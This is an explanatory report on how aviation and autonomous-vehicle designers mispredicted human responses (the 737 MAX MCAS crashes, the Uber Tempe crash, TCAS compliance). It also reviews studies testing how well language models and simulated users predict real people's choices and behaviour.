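One crew survived the fault, on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash. The stick shaker ran throughout, and the airspeed and altitude readings did not match. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

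The crew of flight 610 faced the same disagreement between the sensors. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The pilots countered the first two nose-down movements by MCAS, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but did not fully reverse the last few movements.

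The Ethiopian captain only partly reversed MCAS's first nose-down movement of the stabilizer. After the second, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, the data show two brief nose-up adjustments by the stabilizer motor, which means it was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose for the last time.

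All three crews adjusted the stabilizer, as Boeing had assumed they would, but they did not immediately recognise the fault and follow the procedure for it. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, the procedure's most important step, but only after the aircraft was out of balance. A model that predicted only whether pilots would use the switches could have been right about this crew and still have predicted a safe flight.

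The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. This does not prove that the alerts caused the crashes. The crew that survived also had the stick shaker and the conflicting readings. The NTSB also says that training, system design and pilots' earlier experience influence how people respond. It based its account on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

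The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure on the 737 MAX, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Another was to require the same of other manufacturers. The NTSB also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that tell pilots what to do first when there are many alerts.

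A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better, validated methods had probably appeared since then, but reviews by Wickens and colleagues found no full quantitative validation of any model of pilot error up to 2013.

### What US guidance asks for now

The FAA's current guidance, issued in August 2024, describes an acceptable way, but not the only way, for manufacturers to comply with a binding rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure should verify that the system gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. If the crew might not respond that way, the manufacturer should work out the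 consequences and decide what to change.

The guidance also tells manufacturers to consider pilots' response time and training, the complexity of the task, and anything else happening in the aircraft that could make it harder to cope. If the manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. According to an FAA notice, the law now requires manufacturers to disclose the failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, operates safety-critical functions without a command from the crew.

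All this would have made it harder to overlook the missing alerts. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will correct the failure. The FAA has reason to distrust calculated error rates, because trained analysts in the nuclear industry have been wrong by more than a factor of ten. But assuming that the crew will succeed is also an estimate, since it sets the probability of error at zero, the lowest possible value.

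The results of a simulator test also depend on who takes part. Test pilots who expect a failure may respond faster than an airline crew on an ordinary flight. In its review of the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX crashes, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) includes pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its twelve main topics. The association notes in a later paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, that the industry still lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots.

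### A car that did not expect people to cross

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The software mispredicted her movements while the car was moving, whereas on the 737 MAX people made the faulty prediction years before the accidents. The NTSB's investigation describes how the software made its forecast.

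The software classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its recent movements and the typical goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, but if the software kept classifying them as pedestrians and detected their movement, it could predict that they would cross the road.

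The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as an object with no past movement even though she was steadily crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
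|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the left lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
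| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted no collision for more than four seconds after it first detected the woman the car later hit. At about 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits, and it was still about 50 metres away from her 2.6 seconds before the impact. This calculation ignores any delay in applying the brakes, but it suggests that a correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash.

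Pedestrians were not rare on this part of the road. The city later counted 66 in one day along about 500 feet of it, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. A brick path on the central reservation looked like a walkway, although signs told people not to cross there. Watching the road could have shown Uber that people might cross, whereas the signs and traffic laws showed only what people were supposed to do.

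### The driver who was supposed to step in

When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do in emergencies so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator got no alarm until it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even then, the software planned only to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

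Uber was therefore relying on a second prediction about people, that the operator would watch the road and notice the danger without help. Operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up 1 second before it.

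The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation that rarely requires intervention. Uber's cameras could have revealed such distraction, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings to check on its operators. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also stopped using a second operator in each car less than five months before the crash.

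The two wrong assumptions made each other more dangerous, because an attentive operator might have corrected the software's error and better software would not have needed the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 ways the woman might have walked, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

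After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep a record of an object's past movements when it reclassifies the object. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind prediction because Uber already knew what had happened.

### Collision warnings that pilots do not follow

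Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off if a collision seems possible. To decide how early to give these instructions, known as resolution advisories, its designers assumed that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

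The timing of the pilot's response matters a good deal. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before it passes another aircraft. If the pilot responds as assumed, the aircraft climbs about 460 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to start, it climbs only about 335 feet. If the pilot starts on time but with half the assumed acceleration, it climbs about 420 feet. The 125 feet lost to the late start could determine whether the aircraft nearly collide, which researchers define as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an FAA warning that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection from TCAS.

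Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 radar recordings of US encounters in which the first instruction was to climb or descend. They counted a response if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots met this lenient standard 56% of the time.

Compliance varied widely around this average. Pilots followed 77% of instructions to descend but only 44% of instructions to climb. If the instruction required them to reverse their current climb or descent, they followed it 29% of the time, and during landings on parallel runways this fell to 7%. Nearly all the instructions in that last group were to climb, which would probably have meant abandoning the landing.

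Many of these pilots had good reason to ignore the instruction. US crews may ignore it if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it, or if they think complying would be dangerous. An earlier analysis found that 51% of US advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

European pilots also often differed from the standard assumption. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, analysed a year of radar data from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,373 advisories. They used a stricter test, which required the aircraft to reach the instructed vertical speed:

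| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The improvement at 12 seconds suggests that some pilots were late rather than unwilling, but the second column leaves out advisories that ended sooner, so the two columns cover slightly different sets of events. The radar data also lagged by up to three seconds and sometimes gave the wrong vertical speed. *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) includes a second way of scoring the responses, added after comments on the study. A summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, reports that this method found far fewer cases in which pilots did nothing or went the wrong way. It is unclear which method is better, but the overall conclusion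 was still that compliance was low.

### How the pilot model changes the collision risk

Londner and Moss then tested how much the assumed response affects estimates of safety. They simulated almost four million dangerous encounters and calculated the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A lower ratio means that TCAS provides more protection. They repeated the calculation with four models of whether pilots respond:

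- Pilots always respond.
- Pilots respond 86% of the time in every encounter.
- Pilots respond 66% of the time if the first instruction is to climb or descend, and always respond otherwise.
- The probability of responding to a climb or descend instruction depends on the details of the encounter, and pilots always respond otherwise.

The estimated risk rose with each step down this list. The increase from the first model to the second is unsurprising, because TCAS cannot help if pilots don't follow its instructions. But the last three models have about the same average response rate, so the further increases came from pilots being less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

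Suppose two kinds of encounter are equally common. Without a response from the pilot, the chance of a collision is 1% in the first kind and 3% in the second, and a response always prevents it. Pilots respond 90% of the time in the first kind and 30% in the second, or 60% on average. Using the average for both kinds gives a collision risk of 0.8%, but the true risk is 1.1%. Even with a perfectly measured average response rate, the prediction would be too low by more than a quarter.

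An incorrect model of pilot behaviour can also lead designers to choose the wrong instruction. Londner and Moss point out that an instruction to descend might look safer than one to climb if designers assume pilots always obey, but the instruction to climb could be safer in practice if pilots are more likely to follow it.

Londner and Moss took their response rates mainly from harmless encounters and applied them to dangerous ones, which is an important weakness in their simulations. Pilots who ignore an instruction because they can see the other aircraft is well clear might obey it if a collision looked likely. If so, the last model would overestimate the risk. All four models also assumed that pilots who responded did so with the standard delay and acceleration, so the simulations do not measure the additional risk from late or weak responses.

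### What accidents can and cannot tell us

An accident investigation can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to model. Before the 737 MAX crashes, an engineer could have debated whether pilots would respond in 3 seconds or 10 without noticing that the simulator test had left out most of the alerts. Recordings from the crashes revealed this omission, which better estimates of the response time would not have done.

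But accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often people fail, because investigators study what people did only after something has gone wrong. Two crashes could come from 3 occurrences of a fault or from 300, and the crash reports might look the same. We know in detail how one Lion Air crew coped with MCAS because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. The radar studies of TCAS can provide response rates because they include both pilots who responded well and pilots who didn't.

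A record with no accidents of a given kind can also be misleading. Uber's test vehicles had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and none of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved hitting a pedestrian. Even if every trip had been made under the same conditions, 50,000 trips without a death would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 17,000 trips. The earlier trips were even weaker evidence because Uber had since changed the software and removed the second operator.

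Hindsight makes the missed warning look more obvious than it was. An investigator knows which combination of alerts occurred, but twenty alerts that can each be on or off produce about a million combinations, and it would be unfair to blame a manufacturer for not testing them all. Boeing's omission was easier to avoid, because its engineers could have started with one faulty sensor and listed everything it would set off in the cockpit. Similarly, Uber could have considered that someone might cross the road there without predicting this woman's route.

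Accident reports also reveal only the mistakes in which designers expected too much of people, because those mistakes can injure someone and lead to an investigation. Designers who expect too little may reject a safe design or add unnecessary alarms, and there will be no crash to investigate. The analysts who wrongly expected control-room crews to fail at their second chance to cool the reactor made this kind of mistake, which came to light only because researchers had also recorded the crews that succeeded.

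## Experiments on how well language models predict human choices

Investigators could list Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but a language model that predicts human behavior comes with no such list. Researchers can instead test its predictions against choices people have already made. These experiments mostly measured choices and opinions and rarely measured harm, so any conclusions about harm forecasts are inferences.

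### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Both options have an expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability) of $5. A simple standard of rational choice is to take the option with the higher expected value. People depart from this standard in consistent ways. For example, they tend to gamble on a small chance of a large gain but avoid risk when a gain is likely.

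*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 pairs of gambles from a public dataset. At least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. The models had to predict what a participant would choose, estimate the proportion of participants who would choose each gamble, or simulate a participant by choosing for themselves. They answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

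With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The published error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted that gamble in about 97% of the problems, whereas a majority of people chose it in about 74%. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Estimating proportions and simulating participants gave similar results.

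Having the models answer immediately did not solve the problem. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers correlated best with people's choices, at 0.60, but they looked like a mixture of rational predictions and predictions that ignored the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

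An evaluator with this bias would probably underestimate harm that comes from bad choices. Suppose a betting app offers a 1 in 200 chance of $1,000 for a $10 stake, which loses $5 on average. Based on expected value, the evaluator would predict that nobody will bet. If 40,000 users do, they lose about $200,000 in total. The bias can also lead the evaluator to overestimate harm. It would expect everyone to buy an investment that has an excellent average return but ruins a few buyers. If cautious people stay away, fewer people would be ruined than the evaluator predicted.

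### Why people may not notice the error

Liu and colleagues also tested the inverse task, inferring what a person wants from a choice they made. They borrowed an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For instance, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than choosing it over one.

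With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Both rankings were close to that of a model in which the chooser is noisily rational. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's fell to 0.87, and people's ranking was less close to the rational model's.

People choose less rationally than the language models predict, but interpret other people's choices much as the models do. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated behaviour can look human even when it is inaccurate. Someone who reviews an evaluator's forecasts for plausibility may also overestimate how rationally people choose, and so approve them. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the 9,831 choices, so they could not test this explanation directly, but they cite an earlier study in which people overestimated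 how close others were to being risk-neutral.

The inverse error could also affect severity estimates. Suppose someone takes an expensive loan because they misread the interest rate. An evaluator that treats the choice as evidence of what the borrower wants may conclude the loan is good for them and underestimate the harm of offering it.

### Whether newer models make the same mistake

The models Liu and colleagues tested are now more than two years old. Later models reason much better, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting people who don't reason carefully.

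In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. Frontier reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost exactly like an agent that maximises its expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated with that agent's at only 0.14, and no frontier model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Models without reasoning training were slightly more like people, but the order and wording of the options affected their choices far more than people's. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused most of the difference between the two kinds of model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that "thinking" models chose more rationally.

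The human figure is low partly because Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic ones that expose people's departures from expected value. They also asked the models to make their own choices, not to predict people's, so the results apply most directly to simulations in which a model takes a person's place.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reached a more mixed conclusion with models from 2023 and 2024. In one of its questions, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In another, someone receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the certain option in the first and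 gamble in the second.

On questions about preferences like these, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 matched the majority of people on one question out of six, and Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, more advanced models answered less like people and were correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers out of ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. An evaluator built on a more advanced model might predict fairly well that people will gamble to avoid a loss, but fail to predict that they will misread a medical test result.

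Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the preferences look more human here than in the other studies. Another possible reason is that their questions came from well-known psychology papers, which the models may have seen along with people's answers. The models also predate most training for extended reasoning, which seems to have pushed later models towards choosing by expected value.

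Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested nine models, including several from 2026, on a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They looked for the smallest certain amount that a model would accept instead. On their scale, about 9.5 means choosing by expected value, and lower numbers mean more caution. The models chose for themselves, for another AI, and for a human user whose preferences they had to estimate:

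| Model | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

The first three models made almost no allowance for people's dislike of risk. When Mikaelson and colleagues added that each token was worth $10 to the user, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek became a little more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The rationality bias therefore persists in some recent models but not in others. We can't tell from the figures whether Opus 5 and Kimi K3 allow for the right amount of caution or too much.

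Tests with small sums may also be poor predictors of choices about large ones. When the models chose between dollar amounts, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk at an average payoff of $10. At $10 million, it accepted guaranteed amounts about 8% below the gamble's average value. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, so the model's behavior changed in the same direction as theirs.

### Bets, games and learning from experience

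*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet part of their money on the colour of that box. People bet around a quarter of their money when the split was six to four, and much more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. Someone who used those two models to forecast gambling losses would have overestimated how much people lose on risky bets. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%, so the direction of the error depended on the model.

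Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, had copies of the same model play strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The models cooperated more than people do, and their simulated societies were more uniform. A forecast based on these models might underestimate harm from selfish behaviour, such as overfishing by boats that share a fishery. Some of the uniformity may come from using copies of one model, and a mixture of models might behave differently.

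Cognitive models are a useful comparison because their developers build in some human limitations. *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez, 2024) compared two language models with an instance-based learning model, which chooses actions based on how similar ones turned out. Its memories fade according to assumptions from ACT-R, a cognitive architecture.

Four hundred people each played 40 rounds in a grid with four targets, trying to find the most valuable one. Each step cost points. In the complex version, a less valuable target was much closer to the start than the best one. After each round, the models predicted which target the player would reach next. Their accuracy was:

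| What players could see | Version | Instance-based model | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Simple | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| Whole grid | Complex | 56% | 59% | 52% |
| One cell at a time | Simple | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| One cell at a time | Complex | 38% | 60% | 54% |

The cognitive model was more accurate in the first ten rounds, when it had little data on each player's behaviour, and the two language models caught up as they received more. This may matter for new products, whose users are all beginners at first. But the language models also received a description of the task, and both are small by current standards. The smaller one was more accurate, so a more capable language model is not always a better model of people.

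### Forecasting the results of experiments on people

An evaluator often has to predict how much a change, such as a new warning or a misleading advertisement, will affect people. Experiments measure this as a treatment effect, the average difference between people who receive the change and people who do not.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers under each condition, then predicted each effect by comparing the average answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters' predictions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, in *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions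 and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

The later version of Hewitt and colleagues' study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects. Correlations between predicted and measured effects remained high for experiments that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization cannot explain the whole result. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to those for experts' predictions. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation does not reveal.

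Exaggerated effects could make a harm forecast too high or too low. They would make a misleading advertisement look more dangerous than it is, and a warning look more protective than it is. Suppose a tool injures 1,000 people a year, and an evaluator predicts that a warning label will prevent 40% of the injuries when it really prevents 20%. The evaluator would forecast 600 injuries a year, but the true number would be 800.

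Effects that differ between people are harder to predict. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a diet app helps most users but makes those with an eating disorder worse. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on published field experiments in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or set outside Western countries. An evaluator with these weaknesses might predict the average effect well but miss a harm to one group.

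*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a model can simulate survey answers well without being able to predict effects. For example, a model could reproduce exactly how many people smoke at each age and still be wrong about how many would quit if the price of cigarettes doubled. Researchers need to test the second ability directly, by scoring the model's predictions of how behavior changes.

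*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) did this with much newer models. The models read the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and forecast the results without internet access. Vivalt used only papers released after each model's knowledge cutoff and excluded those whose findings had appeared earlier. The forecasts are therefore close to blind predictions, although nobody can fully rule out that some findings leaked.

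OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Because most of the effects were small, comparing Astra with simple baselines is a better test of its skill. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The line relating results to forecasts had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models, which suggests they exaggerated effects only slightly.

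The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so an evaluator could use the width of a range to decide which forecasts need checking with a real trial.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can forecast how people will respond to something new, but it is weaker evidence about harm. Few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were undesirable, and the models seldom predicted one, so they could be accurate overall and still tend to miss harmful effects. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. A company considering a new chatbot feature may have only a short description of it.

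### Too little variation between simulated people

The ranges in Vivalt's study describe uncertainty about an average. Forecasting rare injuries also requires knowing how much individuals differ, which simple simulations capture poorly. When models reasoned step by step about a random sample of 1,000 of Liu and colleagues' gambles, they gave the same prediction for a given gamble every time, even on a setting meant to produce varied answers. If 60% of people choose one gamble, such a simulation shows everyone making the same choice.

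This explains why, in the gambling study, step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3-70B better at predicting which gamble people would prefer but worse at predicting how many of them would choose it. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.114 to 0.163.

Language models' answers varied too little even before reasoning models. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) described this problem in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, after testing GPT-3.5 on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments. The problem remains in 2026. Mikaelson and colleagues gave a model each choice 50 times and measured the variation in the smallest certain amount it would accept instead of a gamble. For a gamble between 0 and 20 tokens, the standard deviation was 0.31 tokens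 for Claude Opus 5 and less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such consistency is useful in an assistant, but running one of the last three models 50 times to simulate a crowd would in effect repeat one person's answer.

Assigning different demographic profiles to the simulated people, an obvious remedy, did not change Liu and colleagues' conclusions. Their dataset had no personal details about the real participants, so they could not test whether fuller and more accurate descriptions would help. A fixed description also does not capture how real people vary from one moment to the next.

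Missing variation can make a harm forecast too low or too high, as in the example of the driver who has to take back control of a car.

### A model trained on ten million human choices

Researchers can train a language model on records of what people did, instead of relying on what it has picked up from text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described 160 psychological experiments in words and trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each response. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

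Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These averages are geometric means, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. The improvement is moderate, and much of what people did remained unpredictable.

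Centaur also reproduced the variation between people better. In one task, players choose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. Centaur's simulated players scored 54.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.89, and real players scored 52.8, with a standard deviation of 2.90. In another task, some people plan ahead, some repeat what worked before, and some do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture. So language models can reproduce human variation, although Centaur had trained on tasks of this kind.

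Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks. Centaur still predicted people better than the alternative models when a familiar task had a new story, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three. It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data, but its predictions there were much less certain. It gave people's answers a typical probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

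Critics mostly object to the conclusion Binz and colleagues drew from these results, that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, so it cannot become such a theory however well it predicts. The same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that Centaur's output resembles people's without respecting the constraints in theories of human learning.

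Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on economic games in which the other player was either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. It predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and the agent's with only 35%, so it does not simply fit any behaviour it is given. This doesn't answer the main objection, because a model trained on human data would be expected to do worse on an artificial agent whether or not it contained a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues' stronger defence is that Centaur is a useful tool for developing theories, and they used its predictions to do so in a case study.

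A model's explanations of its predictions also don't establish why people made those choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a model for predicting choices from the same collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues used. The model's written reasoning cited dozens of psychological mechanisms, some of which, such as "choice overload", are hard to apply to a choice between two gambles. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that a plausible reason given with a useful prediction may still be a rationalisation. To count as an explanation, it would have to pass a test that a model would fail if it could only predict choices and produce plausible reasons for them. For example, if the model's explanation is that people avoided a gamble because they dislike losses, researchers could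 describe the same amounts as gains and see whether the choices change as that explanation implies.

An evaluator with accurate predictions may not need to know the mechanism behind people's choices if a product is much like those in its data. The mechanism matters more when conditions change, because it helps us judge which patterns will continue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that several models, including Centaur and GPT-5, chose differently from people in a task where players set their own goals. This is some evidence of a limit to such predictions, because people using a new AI system also choose what to do with it, and a forecast that starts from the wrong goals may leave out the use that causes the injury.

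## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

Simulating a user of an AI system is harder for a language model than predicting a single choice, because the model has to behave like a person through a whole conversation, in which each message affects the next. Researchers have begun to test how well simulated users do this by giving them and real people the same tasks.

### How a test with simulated users works

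A tester gives a language model a persona and a goal, has the model talk to the system being tested, and scores the conversation. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether chatbots can teach hospital patients to look after themselves at home. Each simulated patient has diagnoses and medicines from a real hospital record, along with an assigned level of education, a personality such as anxious or distrustful, and limits on how well they understand medical information and remember past illnesses. The patient and the chatbot talk until the chatbot has covered the necessary topics, while another model checks for out-of-character replies.

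A judge model then counts the topics the chatbot covered, looks for unsafe advice, and marks the simulated patient's answers to six questions about the treatment plan. The best chatbot, GPT-5.5, scored 0.70 out of 1 for topics and 0.72 for the patient's comprehension. Anxious and distrustful simulated patients scored lower on comprehension with every chatbot.

As Jang and colleagues point out, the comprehension score does not measure how much a real patient would learn. The simulated patient can see the full conversation when it answers the questions, whereas a real patient may have to recall the advice days later. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients and rated how well they matched their personas, but a simulated patient can seem realistic to a doctor without learning as real patients do.

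### Customers who are too easy to help

The most thorough comparisons use τ-bench, a test of AI agents that serve the customers of an airline and an online shop. A simulated customer receives instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the records are correct.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 31 simulators and 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Someone who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would have expected the agent to fail in 22.2% of tasks instead of 36.4%, underestimating its failure rate by about 40%.

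The way simulators write may explain why they made the agent's job easier. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a customer might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people sometimes accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. Zhou and colleagues identified these habits by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are rough. The study also does not show which habits made the agent's job easier.

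People also rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales of three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points for how human the agent seemed and by 0.83 points for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

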